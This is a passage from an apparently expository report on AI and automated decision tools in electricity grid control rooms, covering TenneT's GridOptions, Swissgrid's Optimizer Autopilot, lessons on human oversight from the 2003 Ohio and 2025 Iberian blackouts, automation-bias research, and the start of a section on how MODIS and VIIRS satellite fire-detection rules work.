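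GridOptions, which TenneT describes as AI, is an optimisation tool that combines exhaustive calculation, random sampling and a standard algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network. No part of it learns from examples. Machine learning appears in the paper only as one possible way to make the tool faster.

GridOptions isn't trained on data, so it can't become unreliable because conditions have drifted from its training data, and an engineer with the same grid model and forecast can recalculate any plan. It can still make errors if the forecast is wrong or the grid model doesn't show that a line is out for maintenance. Its DC equations also ignore voltage. The AC recalculation exposes a plan that looks safe only under the DC equations, but it can't recover a good plan that the first steps discarded. The tool also doesn't yet consider voltage angles, and a large difference in angle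 can prevent operators from carrying out a switching action.

The version TenneT first put into service gives operators a fixed shortlist of plans and only recalculates the flows for those plans each day. Calculating new plans every evening took too long, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans each time. The search for new plans runs separately on data from past days, and the developers update the list perhaps once a month, after going through the candidates with the operators.

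The shortlist is probably the best safeguard in the arrangement, because the operators have studied every plan before they need it. However, a list built from past days may contain no suitable plan for a day unlike any of them.

### A user study with eight operators

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how well operators could work with GridOptions. All eight senior operators who use it took part, one at a time, in the control room. Each filled in a questionnaire about trust, then did 11 small tasks, such as finding the hours with overloads. Three came back for a second session with a few larger tasks, which the researchers recorded. Two had done very well in the first session, and the researchers added a third who had done less well to see whether that made a difference.

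| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the 11 tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the steps the designers expected | 100 | 3 |
| Similarity between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

Four operators completed all the tasks without help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings, two needed help more often, and nobody failed a task. The trust score comes from a group that had little experience with AI tools and was neutral about relying on them, but positive about what such tools could do for their work.

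The study shows that operators can navigate the tool. But a workload of zero suggests that the tasks were easy, and Viebahn and colleagues note that a more stressful situation might give different results. "Success" means that an operator took the right steps on the screen. The researchers did not measure whether operators chose good plans, and they had no comparison group working without the tool. TenneT staff both developed the tool and led the study.

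The largest gap is that the researchers never showed the operators a poor recommendation. They acknowledge this and suggest testing it. Until someone does, nobody knows how often operators would notice a bad plan, and experiments on automation bias give little reason to assume they always would.

The recordings show where an operator could miss a mistake. The researchers broke an operator's work with the tool into 20 steps. In the fourth, the operator chooses which forecast to load, and this determines everything on the later screens. If the operator loaded an old forecast, all the tables would be wrong but would still agree with each other. Operators sometimes skipped the last two steps, opening the switching drawing and reading off the exact switches, because they already knew the plan. This is reasonable with a fixed shortlist, but an operator who does it would not notice if a drawing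 had changed since the last time.

Viebahn and colleagues argue that the design reduces the danger. The tool presents several plans with evidence for and against each, so the operator has to compare them instead of clicking "accept". This probably helps when one plan is worse than the others, but it doesn't help when the forecast is wrong, because the error affects every plan.

TenneT could test this directly by planting errors, but eight operators can't provide much evidence. If each were shown one bad plan and all eight noticed the error, the true miss rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. Bringing that upper limit below 5% would take about 60 planted errors without a miss, or seven to eight per operator, and by then the operators would be expecting them.

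TenneT's next ideas would make the tool more interactive. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, point out that information still flows only from GridOptions to the operator. They asked operators to think aloud at work and then designed three ways of working together:

- For the day ahead, when forecasts still disagree, the operator asks for plans under two different forecasts and has the tool test each plan against the other forecast.
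- During the day, the operator fixes the layout of one substation and asks the tool to optimise a second, building up a plan in stages.
- After an unexpected outage, the operator names a region and asks for an answer within five minutes that would also survive the next failure.

These are designs, so there are no results yet. The last one would change the operator's position most. An operator with an evening to decide can look through a table of plans and ask a colleague, but after an outage, with lines already overloaded, there may only be time to accept or reject the plan.

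### A Swiss tool that orders energy by itself

Swissgrid's *Balancing Roadmap Switzerland* describes the three layers of reserves the company keeps to balance production and consumption. Primary reserves across continental Europe respond automatically within 30 seconds. Secondary reserves follow an automatic signal that Swissgrid sends every second and reach full output within five minutes. Tertiary reserves are slower, because a plant needs an order at least two and a half minutes before it starts to change its output and then takes ten minutes to complete the change.

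Tertiary energy is usually cheaper than secondary energy, so when Swissgrid can foresee a shortfall, it can save money by ordering tertiary energy in advance and using less secondary energy. This also keeps the faster secondary reserves free for emergencies. Operators used to make these decisions themselves, and Swissgrid admits that on busy days they often had no time to analyse all the data.

Unlike GridOptions, the Optimizer Autopilot uses machine learning. According to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025), a set of slides for companies on the Swiss electricity market, a model trained on two years of data forecasts the imbalance. An optimisation program then looks for the cheapest way to cover it. The tool sends the orders without human approval, and by November 2025 it accounted for 96% of activations. The slides do not explain why people carried out the other 4%.

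The tool may give only a fairly narrow range of orders. In Swissgrid's roadmap of February 2026, its job is to activate tertiary energy. In 2025 it could also use an even slower product from a European trading platform that has since closed. It chooses among existing offers from suppliers, who have had to show that their plants meet Swissgrid's technical requirements. At the time of the roadmap, each offer covered 5 to 100 MW for 15 minutes. The secondary reserves still follow their own automatic signal, which normally corrects the tool's mistakes.

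Suppose the tool forecasts a shortfall of 200 MW and orders 200 MW of tertiary energy, but the real shortfall is 130 MW. Switzerland then has 70 MW too much, and the secondary reserves reduce production by that amount. Swissgrid pays for energy in both directions, but the grid stays in balance.

### From an ignored adviser to an autopilot

The tool began as an adviser, like GridOptions. Several master's theses had suggested that AI could choose balancing energy better than people, and Swissgrid started a trial in November 2023. From May 2024, the tool gave recommendations to operators, who were sceptical because they had been doing the job for decades. They hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought interns into the control centre to help increase usage.

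Swissgrid's teams then decided to "simply give it a try" and let the tool carry out its own recommendations. They began planning this in January 2025, and the first version of the autopilot went live in April, according to the roadmap, or in May, according to the slides. Swissgrid's project page, *Optimizer Autopilot*, describes the result as a "pilot application".

A year of giving advice could have been a good test of the tool's forecasts, because Swissgrid could compare each one with the imbalance that followed, whether or not an operator had used it. But if operators rarely followed the tool's recommendations, there was much less evidence about what happens when its own orders change the imbalance it is trying to predict. Swissgrid hasn't published what the tool had to achieve before it could act alone, or how it performed in tests before then.

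The story also shows a weakness of keeping a human in the loop. A person who has to study and approve a recommendation for each of the day's 96 quarter-hours may not have time for anything else, so the Swiss operators ignored the tool. TenneT avoids the problem because its operators choose a plan once, in the evening, from a short list.

### How much better the autopilot is

The Swissgrid slides compare the autopilot with the operators. The average error in forecasting the imbalance fell from 81 MW to 51 MW. Compared with the operators, the autopilot used 26% more of the slower, cheaper reserves and 28% less secondary energy. Swissgrid projected that annual costs would fall from €256 million to €198 million.

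The cheaper approach relies more on orders placed in advance, so Swissgrid more often has to order energy in the opposite direction as well, as in the 70 MW example. These mistakes, called "counter-activations", rose by about 10%. The slides call this "the riskier, but economically optimal path". The risk is mostly financial as long as the secondary reserves can cover the error. Safety therefore depends on the largest error, but Swissgrid gives only the average, which is 51 MW. The largest imbalance in the Swiss grid in the first half of 2025 was 959 MW, and the average error doesn't show how good the forecast was in that quarter-hour.

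Other figures are consistent with this, but none isolates the tool's effect. Swissgrid (2026) reported in a January media release that it had activated 22% less secondary energy in the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier. It attributes only part of this reduction to the tool, and companies had also improved their solar forecasts. In its annual results, Swissgrid (2026) reported that procurement costs fell from 684.5 million francs to 462.6 million, but both totals include the cost of energy lost in the lines.

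Estimates of the saving also vary. Swissgrid's annual report puts it at "tens of millions of francs", while Swissinfo, the Swiss public broadcaster's international service, gives €20 million. At the projected rate of €58 million a year, the saving over the last eight months of 2025 would have been about €39 million. The tool very probably saves money, but perhaps less than the slides suggest.

### The price change of January 2026

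All these figures are for 2025, and on 1 January 2026 Swissgrid changed the conditions in which the tool works. Companies on the Swiss electricity market trade through balance groups, accounts in which supply and demand should match. Before then, Swissgrid penalised a group for any deviation from its schedule, even one that helped the grid. Since the change, it has rewarded deviations that help and penalised those that make the imbalance worse.

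The change is sensible because it gives companies a reason to correct an imbalance before Swissgrid has to pay for reserves. But they may now correct the same imbalance as the tool. If the tool predicts a shortfall of 200 MW and orders 200 MW, and companies that also saw the shortfall add 120 MW, Switzerland ends up with a surplus of 120 MW. The companies may respond to that as well, and the grid can start to swing between surplus and shortfall.

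This is a distribution shift with a known date: the forecasting model was trained on two years of data in which companies had little reason to behave this way, so it couldn't anticipate their reactions. Those reactions are also not independent, because Swissgrid publishes the imbalance within about 15 minutes and every company sees the same number. A trading group may deviate by up to 50 MW if it has deposited enough collateral. If ten groups each deviated by 50 MW in the same direction, the balance would shift by 500 MW, about ten times the tool's average error.

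Seven weeks before the change, Swissgrid's data scientists told the market to expect "fundamental challenges" for the tool and discussed two remedies. The first was to train a new model on recent data only, which would do better in the few situations in which companies react but worse in all the others. The second was to keep the old model, add a new one and train a third program to combine the two. Both remedies required data that would not exist until the new prices were in force. Swissgrid also planned more monitoring and alarms, dashboards, joint training and a weekly newsletter for its specialists. It recommended that companies change their positions in small steps to avoid oscillations, and many of the companies planned to start slowly.

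In its February 2026 roadmap, Swissgrid writes that it is working continuously to improve the tool, but it gives no forecast error for the new conditions. The 37% improvement of 2025 therefore can't be assumed to hold in 2026.

### What happens when the Swiss tool fails

In its slides, roadmap and articles about the autopilot, Swissgrid does not describe what happens when the tool fails. It mentions no limit on how much energy the tool may order at once, or any run-time check that an order must pass. It does not explain what takes over if the data stop arriving, how an operator switches the tool off, or how often operators have overruled it. Swissgrid may well have all of these arrangements, but outsiders cannot assess them.

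The design of the reserves suggests that if the tool stopped, the secondary reserves would keep responding to the imbalance, and operators could order tertiary energy themselves, as they did before 2025. This would probably cost more but should not endanger the grid, as long as the operators notice and are still in practice. Because the tool handles 96% of activations, they get far less practice than they used to.

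A wrong order is more serious than no order. If Switzerland were 300 MW short and a faulty measurement led the tool to order 300 MW less production, the shortfall would grow to 600 MW. The grid would draw on secondary reserves to cover it and, if those ran out, on primary reserves from the whole continent. A correcting order for tertiary energy would need at least 12.5 minutes to take full effect. A cap on the size of an order would limit the damage, but Swissgrid has not published one.

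The operators' role is hard to judge for the same reason. Swissgrid writes that the operators keep an overview and "regularly check and categorise the results". These checks can show over days or weeks that the forecasts are getting worse. Whether they can also stop a single bad order depends on how soon the operators look and what alarms they get.

### Three modes of control

AI4REALNET, the European research project whose tests on simulated grids were described earlier, also supported the GridOptions user study. The project distinguishes three modes of control. In AI-assisted human control, the AI makes suggestions and a person decides and acts. In co-learning, the person and the AI work out solutions together and learn from each other. In full AI control, the AI decides and acts, and people certify it.

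GridOptions clearly belongs to AI-assisted human control, as Viebahn and colleagues write. The designs by Koster and colleagues would move it towards co-learning by letting the operator steer the search. It would still fall short of full co-learning, because the tool would recalculate on request but not learn from the operator's choices.

The Optimizer Autopilot has a human on the loop and comes closest to full AI control, but only for one narrow job. Swissgrid has not publicly described who approved the tool for automatic use or what criteria they applied.

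| | GridOptions (TenneT) | Optimizer Autopilot (Swissgrid) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which substations to split the next day | How much tertiary energy to order |
| Learned component | None | Forecast of the imbalance |
| Who acts | The operator | The tool |
| Time to check before action | Hours | Minutes at most |
| Usual result of a small error | A line runs closer to its limit | Extra cost |
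| Published test of human oversight | Eight operators, no bad recommendations | None described |

You cannot tell how dangerous a tool is from whether it advises or acts. The Swiss tool acts alone, but an automatic system corrects its ordinary mistakes within minutes. The Dutch tool, GridOptions, only gives advice, but if an operator follows bad advice and splits the wrong substation, no automatic system reverses the split. The next line failure could then overload neighbouring lines. The operator is the main safeguard for GridOptions, so it matters a great deal that nobody has tested whether operators catch a bad plan.

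In North America, control rooms have begun using language models for paperwork. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, agreed in 2025 to test Genie, a program from the software company OATI. *MIT Technology Review* reported that July that Genie would scan notices of planned outages and write reports on them, which engineers had been doing with keyword searches. CAISO told the magazine that it would judge the program after several rounds of testing and might automate more if the results were reliable. Old notices would make a good test because engineers already know which outages they contain. Even if the program found every outage in 300 independent notices, its miss rate could still be as high as 1%. A single missed outage could matter because the grid model would show a line in service that was actually out, and every N-1 calculation would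 then be based on an incorrect model of the grid.

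## What two blackouts show about the human operator

A grid company that relies on its operators to catch an AI system's mistakes assumes that they will notice a problem, understand it and still have time to act. The two blackouts described here show how easily one of these steps can fail, although AI caused neither. In Ohio in 2003, ordinary alarm software stopped working and the operators did not know. In Spain in 2025, voltages rose faster than anyone could switch equipment by hand.

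### Ohio, 14 August 2003

Shortly after 4 p.m. on August 14, 2003, a blackout hit parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The affected area had 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Some places had no power for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

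The trouble began at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. Its operators relied on a program that raised an alarm whenever a line tripped or a reading left its normal range. At 14:14 the program stalled without any message. The screens stayed on and no alarms came in, just as on a quiet afternoon. The program's server failed at 14:41, and its backup failed at 14:54. IT staff restarted the main server but did not check with the operators that the alarms worked again.

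A second safeguard was out of use at MISO, the organisation that oversaw grid reliability in much of the Midwest. Its state estimator, a program that combines thousands of measurements into one consistent picture of the grid, normally ran every few minutes and supplied the data for N-1 calculations. Shortly after noon it gave poor results because its data didn't show that one line was out. An analyst turned off the automatic runs, fixed the problem and forgot to turn them back on. A colleague noticed more than an hour later, but by then another line outage was missing from the data and causing errors. The estimator was not fully working again until 16:04.

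| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm program stalls |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips at 44% of its rated load |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips at 88% |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line trips at 93% |
| 15:39–16:08 | Smaller lines in northern Ohio fail one after another |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis–Star line trips, and the failures begin to spread beyond northern Ohio |
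| 16:10:36–16:10:45 | Lines trip across Michigan, and the Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |

The first three lines tripped while carrying less than their rated load because they had sagged into trees that the company had allowed to grow too tall. A program that compared each line's flow with its limit would have found nothing wrong beforehand, because the limits assumed clear space under the wires.

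After the first line tripped, the N-1 criterion required the operators to prepare for the loss of another. They had 26 minutes before the second line tripped, but they didn't know about the first. Other people had noticed that something was wrong. Staff at a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, MISO's staff phoned too, and a nuclear plant reported voltage swings. But FirstEnergy's screens showed no alarms, and for a long time its operators believed the screens over the calls. They recognised the computer failure only at about 15:42, 88 minutes after it began.

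Investigators concluded that from about 15:46 only deliberately cutting off at least 1,500 MW of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron might have stopped the blackout, and that even this may have been too late. That was about 2.4% of the demand in the area that later lost power. Operators who had just learned that their information was wrong were in a poor position to order the cut.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force considers the blackout preventable. The operators had almost two hours between the alarm failure and the loss of the Sammis–Star line, including an hour after the first of the three lines tripped, but they lacked an accurate picture of their own grid.

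### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was much faster, and it was the first in Europe caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate it. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists many interacting causes, most of them related to voltage control.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which does no net work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Power plants can lower the voltage by absorbing it, and operators can also connect large coils called shunt reactors to do so. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. If such a plant absorbs 20 units while producing 100 MW, it absorbs 10 units at 50 MW and none after it disconnects. So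 when a plant disconnects because the voltage is too high, the voltage rises further for the plants still connected.

The grid also had hardly any room for error. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while the usual European maximum is 420. Power plants only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age, and some were set to disconnect at lower voltages. Several large conventional plants also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

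The timeline below combines ENTSO-E's briefing on the expert panel's findings, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), with Power Magazine's summary of the full report, *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | Power and voltage on the Iberian grid oscillate |
| 12:19–12:22 | A second, slower oscillation involves much of Europe |
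| 12:32:00 | Voltages, which had settled below 420 kilovolts, begin to rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
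| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, trips and the grid collapses |

The collapse came 27 seconds after the first disconnection in the cascade. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, which was all the demand on both mainland grids. Restoring power took up to 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

Automatic protection did not help. Both countries had schemes that cut off customers in stages when the frequency falls. The panel confirmed that these schemes met their requirements, so they would have passed verification, but they were designed for a shortage of generation and their specification did not cover this kind of emergency. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. The panel's simulations also indicate that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy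 spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

### When the Spanish operators could still have acted

After 12:32:57 no person could have stopped the cascade, because the second disconnection followed 19 seconds after the first and the third about a second after that. In the 57 seconds before 12:32:57, voltages were rising and operators still had equipment that could have lowered them. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E. Operators had to decide to connect the rest and switch it in by hand, and they ran out of time.

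The operators had disconnected some of those reactors themselves a few minutes earlier, because the voltage had repeatedly dropped too low during the oscillations and disconnecting a reactor raises it. To calm the oscillations, they had also reduced exports and put lines back into service, which left each line more lightly loaded and so raised the voltage further. Each step was a reasonable response to the problem at that moment. In the ten minutes after the second oscillation, the operators could have reconnected reactors as a precaution, but voltages were within limits, so they had no obvious reason to.

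The best opportunities probably came hours earlier. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) describes several of them. EPRI is an American research institute for the power industry, and two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review. Both own power plants, so they have an interest in how the blame falls between plants and Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator. EPRI also wrote the review on the basis of the panel's interim report. Its factual points are still useful:

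- On the evening before, one of two power plants that Red Eléctrica had scheduled to control voltage in the south-west reported that it could not run. Red Eléctrica did not replace it, and the next day fewer large plants were controlling voltage than on any other day of 2025 up to then.
- On 22 April, voltage in the south-west had jumped by about 20 kilovolts in under two minutes and disconnected some grid users.
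- At around 10:30 on the day of the blackout, high voltage disconnected some large customers. The operators continued to switch reactors by hand and did not start extra hydroelectric plants, which can help to steady voltage and are often quick to start.

EPRI considers running extra hydroelectric plants a standard precaution on other grids. It does not show that they would have prevented this blackout, and it acknowledges that public reports do not explain why operators left them off. The panel's simulations, however, indicate that a larger margin of reactive power could have stopped the cascade.

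In Spain, voltages first varied significantly at about 10:30, two hours before the first plant in the cascade disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had about the same amount of time after their alarms stopped. In both cases, the final collapse was too fast for people to respond, so operators had to act during the two hours before it. The Spanish operators knew more than the American ones. In phone recordings that EPRI reviewed, they discuss the shortage of voltage-controlling plants in the south.

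### Supervising a machine that is usually right

As control rooms are automated, their operators watch more and do less. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate the tasks they understand and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. But people lose skills they rarely use, and even a motivated person cannot stay attentive for much longer than half an hour to a screen on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

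Her paper was an analysis, but Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested part of the idea in a 1999 experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions and some without. The computer was usually right, and the instruments were always right and always visible, so the students could have caught its mistakes. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (Qadir and Mumtaz, 2026) recounts that students with the computer performed worse than those without it, because they missed events it failed to report and followed its advice when it was wrong.

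Automation bias takes two forms, following bad advice and missing a problem that the system doesn't report, and they call for different safeguards. Requiring human approval of every recommendation can help with bad advice, because the operator has a message to check. It doesn't help when the system fails to report a problem, as in Ohio, because the operator then has nothing to react to.

Qadir and Mumtaz also cite a later review in which wrong advice made users 26% more likely to reach a wrong decision. This is a relative increase, so an error rate of 20% would rise to about 25%. Such a tool can still reduce errors on average. If it is right nine times out of ten, and correct advice cuts the error rate from 20% to 10%, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 25% = 11.5%, well below the original 20%. But when the tool is wrong, operators make more mistakes than they would without it.

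### Are experts less easily misled?

Studies of students in a simple simulator may not predict how people who have run a grid for 20 years behave. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared 37 studies of people who make decisions with AI support. Many used artificial tasks or did not test the tool's intended users. Some found clear automation bias and others found little or none. Results differed even among studies of experts who received a single recommendation and could accept or reject it.

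Deep knowledge of a field may help some experts do better. Ziadeh and Knoche note that people with such knowledge depend less on the AI's explanation of a particular recommendation, because they can often judge the case from the raw data. A doctor who can choose a treatment from the patient's records can also check the AI's choice. This would make automation bias weakest where experts do familiar work with the underlying data in front of them. It also implies that experts lose much of their advantage when a case is unlike any they have seen, or when the screen shows only the AI's conclusion.

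Qadir and Mumtaz describe a pattern in which beginners rely on AI too much and experts too little. They cite research showing that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same error. An expert who rejects most recommendations will score well on a test for automation bias, but is not overseeing the system well if many of the rejected recommendations were good.

Almost none of this research involved grid operators. TenneT's user study had eight of them but never showed them bad advice. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a more demanding test. A neural network suggests how to prevent overloads after a possible equipment failure, while the researchers record how long the operator takes, how many changes the operator makes to the grid and how far the grid ends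 up outside its limits. They also measure mental effort from variations in the time between heartbeats, which shrink as that effort increases.

The remaining violations show whether the final decision was good. Counting how often operators agree with the AI would not show this, because a grid problem usually has several acceptable solutions. But Wenskovitch and colleagues tried the method on only one pilot participant, so their study cannot show how often operators in general accept bad advice, and nobody seems to have published a reliable figure.

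### What an operator needs in order to help

The blackouts and the experiments suggest four conditions for useful oversight. The first is enough time to notice a problem, work out its cause, choose an action and carry it out. The equipment often determines how long the last step takes, as with the 12.5 minutes for a tertiary reserve order in Switzerland.

A common compromise is to let a system act unless a person vetoes the action within a set time. This veto protects the grid only if the person can check the proposal in that time. With a 30-second window, an operator who needs three minutes to run an N-1 calculation can only guess or trust the system. Warnings must also leave enough time to act. The organisers of the 2021 L2RPN competition accepted an agent's alarm only if it came at least ten minutes before a failure, but in Spain, voltages were still within limits one minute before the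 first plants in the cascade disconnected.

Operators also need information that does not come from the system they are checking. The phone calls to FirstEnergy were valuable because the callers had their own instruments. An AI tool's explanation of its advice is not independent in this way, because if a faulty meter gives the tool a wrong reading, the explanation will rest on the same reading.

Even separate tools may share a wrong model of the grid. In 2023, according to EPRI, control-room software in Brazil misrepresented how wind and solar plants behaved. The operators did not know that their grid was at risk, and the loss of a single line led to a blackout for about 30 million people. An operator who used that software to check an AI proposal would have been falsely reassured.

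In Spain, operators lacked some of the information they needed. According to pv magazine, a solar trade publication, the panel found that they could not see in real time how much reactive power the grid needed compared with what power plants were supplying. The operators' frequent switching also made their other tools less useful. EPRI counts more than 100 manual actions that affected voltage that morning. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, put five lines back into service and changed two settings on the direct-current link. That is one action every 25 seconds, while the software that checks for dangerous failures typically runs every five to fifteen minutes, so the grid would have changed by the time a check finished.

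Skill is harder to assess, because an operator may have excelled at running a grid that has since changed. Experienced operators know how large spinning generators behave, but EPRI warns that this knowledge is an incomplete guide to a grid with many solar plants and batteries. Solar plants and batteries can fail with little warning. Operators may also get used to warning signs, such as voltage exceeding its limit, if they recur on many days and nothing happens. Engineers call this normalisation of deviance, and it may also affect people who supervise an AI tool that often makes small, harmless errors.

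Automation also reduces practice, as it has for the Swiss operators. Qadir and Mumtaz cite a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better than others during practice but 17% worse in an exam without the AI. The students were still learning, and experienced operators may keep their skills for longer, but new operators who start work alongside an autopilot are in much the same position as the students.

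Finally, operators must be free to refuse a recommendation or take an expensive precaution. In the Spanish phone recordings, operators mention the market's merit order, which ranks plants by price, as an obstacle to getting more plants running in the south. It is unclear from the recordings whether they thought they were allowed to depart from it. EPRI also cites Red Eléctrica's own report that it chose emergency measures by price, not effectiveness. A law can require human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for some systems, but an operator who expects criticism for every unnecessary expense will hesitate to intervene.

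The cost of a refusal can be small. Swissgrid's projected saving of €58 million a year from the autopilot averages about €1,650 per quarter-hour, so an operator who wrongly stopped it for an hour would cost the company less than €7,000 on average. Swissgrid could tell its operators in advance that it accepts such costs. On a grid where a refusal means paying several large plants to start, the same policy would be much more expensive, and the company would need clearer rules on when to accept the cost.

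### Training, drills and better displays

Simulator training is the most obvious remedy, but current simulators are not good enough for some of the most important exercises. EPRI notes that many cannot reproduce the fast changes on grids with a lot of solar and wind power. An operator who trains on such a simulator may come to assume that there is always time for another manual step. Training standards also differ across Europe, where some grid companies train operators only on the job. North American operators must pass a common certification, and the nuclear industry has international standards for how accurate a training simulator must be.

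The European panel's voluntary recommendations include regular defence drills, and joint exercises in restoring power at least every three years, according to Power Magazine. Joint exercises are useful because companies have to work together after a blackout. But at that minimum rate, an operator would take part in about ten over a 30-year career, which is too few to keep a skill fresh. Shorter exercises within each control room would have to provide most of the practice.

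Some of those exercises should include unannounced failures. A trainer could stop the alarm program halfway through a simulated shift and measure how long the operators take to notice, which took FirstEnergy's operators 88 minutes. The trainer could also insert a plausible but harmful recommendation into an AI adviser's output. People in a drill expect trouble and will probably do better than on a normal shift, so a bad result is much more informative than a good one, which only shows what operators can do at their most alert.

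An inexpensive separate program can also detect a silent software failure by sending a test alarm through the whole system every minute and warning the operators if it does not arrive. This would have exposed the failure in Ohio at about 14:15, some 50 minutes before the first of the three lines tripped. A light showing that the alarm program is running would be less reliable, since a program can keep running without processing any alarms.

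Displays of uncertainty are harder to judge. A forecast of 200 MW with a likely range of 50 to 350 MW should encourage more caution than the figure of 200 MW alone. However, the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche compare had mixed results on the effect of extra information. In one, a summary of the model's training data and known weaknesses reduced automation bias, but in others such summaries had no effect. More information also means more work, and overloaded users tend either to accept whatever the AI recommends or to stop using it. Ziadeh and Knoche also describe a risk that people who can adjust a tool may trust its results too much because they feel the results are partly their own. TenneT's designs for a more interactive tool could have this effect.

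A display also can't show uncertainty that the software hasn't detected. The alarm program in Ohio had stopped, so it gave no warning that its information was unreliable. Operators would probably gain more from simple facts about the state of their tools, such as the time of the last complete N-1 calculation and the number of switching actions since then. In Spain, a direct display of the remaining reactive power margin might have given operators a reason to act while voltages were still normal.

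The remedy for events that last seconds is more automation. The panel recommends that grid operators let shunt reactors switch automatically, and EPRI reports that RTE in France already does this with about half of its shunt reactors. The controllers are simple devices that respond to local voltage, so engineers can test them far more thoroughly than a neural network. They would also spare operators much of the hectic switching they did on the morning of the Spanish blackout. But operators also notice through that switching when voltage has become unusually sensitive, so a control room with automatic shunt reactors would need an alarm for when the controllers switch more often than normal.

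## How established satellite fire products are validated

Fire agencies have used automatic fire maps from satellites for more than twenty years, so researchers know much more about the errors in these maps than about those of any AI tool in a control room. The best-known maps come from MODIS, an instrument on NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites that detects fires in pixels 1 km wide, and VIIRS, which is on three newer American satellites and has pixels 375 m wide. Engineers wrote the detection rules for both by hand, and these products are the baseline that a machine-learning detector has to beat.

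### How a sensor finds a fire smaller than its pixel

A sensor records only the total radiation from each pixel, so it can detect a small fire only if the fire noticeably raises that total. By Planck's law, the brightness of a surface at wavelength λ (in micrometres) and temperature T (in kelvins) is proportional to 1/(e^(14,388/λT) − 1). At 4 micrometres, a fire at 1,000 K is about 4,500 times as bright as an equal area of ground at 300 K (27 °C). If the fire fills a small share p of the pixel, it adds about 4,500p times the ground's radiation.

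The table applies this to a 25 m² fire. The last column gives the rise in apparent temperature, the temperature at which uniform ground would produce the same reading.

| Pixel width | Share of pixel on fire | Added radiation at 4 micrometres | Rise in apparent temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.0025% | 11% | 3 K |
| 375 m | 0.018% | 80% | 16 K |
| 50 m | 1% | 45 times the background | 140 K |

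These figures leave out reflected sunlight, absorption by the atmosphere and sensor noise, any of which can hide an 11% increase. The figures also show why newer satellites such as FireSat use much smaller pixels.

At 11 micrometres, the same fire is only about 29 times as bright as the ground and adds less than 0.1% to the brightness of a 1 km pixel. Detection software therefore compares the two wavelengths. A sun-baked field looks warm at both, but a small fire looks warmer at the shorter one.

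*The New VIIRS 375 m active fire detection data product* (Schroeder, Oliva and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial with a real fire. One night in July 2013, VIIRS passed over a bonfire near Rio de Janeiro that covered about 5 m² and burned at about 1,000 K. The fire raised the pixel's apparent temperature by 10 K, enough to pass all the night-time detection tests. This shows that VIIRS can detect a fire that small, though a single bonfire can't establish whether such detections are typical.

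### The rules inside the MODIS and VIIRS products

Giglio, Schroeder and Justice (2016), in *The collection 6 MODIS active fire detection algorithm and fire products*, describe how the software handles a daytime pixel over land:

1. It sets aside pixels that are cold or bright enough to be cloud, along with pixels on the coast, and does not look for fire there.
2. It keeps a pixel only if its apparent temperature at 4 micrometres, and the gap between its temperatures at 4 and 11 micrometres, are both at least 5 K above the average for a wide strip of surrounding land. The gap must also exceed 10 K.
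3. It compares the pixel with its neighbours, in a window of up to 21 by 21 pixels. The gap has to exceed the neighbours' average by more than 6 K and by 3.5 times their typical variation, and the 4-micrometre temperature has to pass a similar test. A pixel above 360 K skips this comparison.
4. It rejects common lookalikes, such as sunlight glinting off water, desert edges and clearings in tropical forest.
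5. It gives each remaining fire pixel a confidence score.

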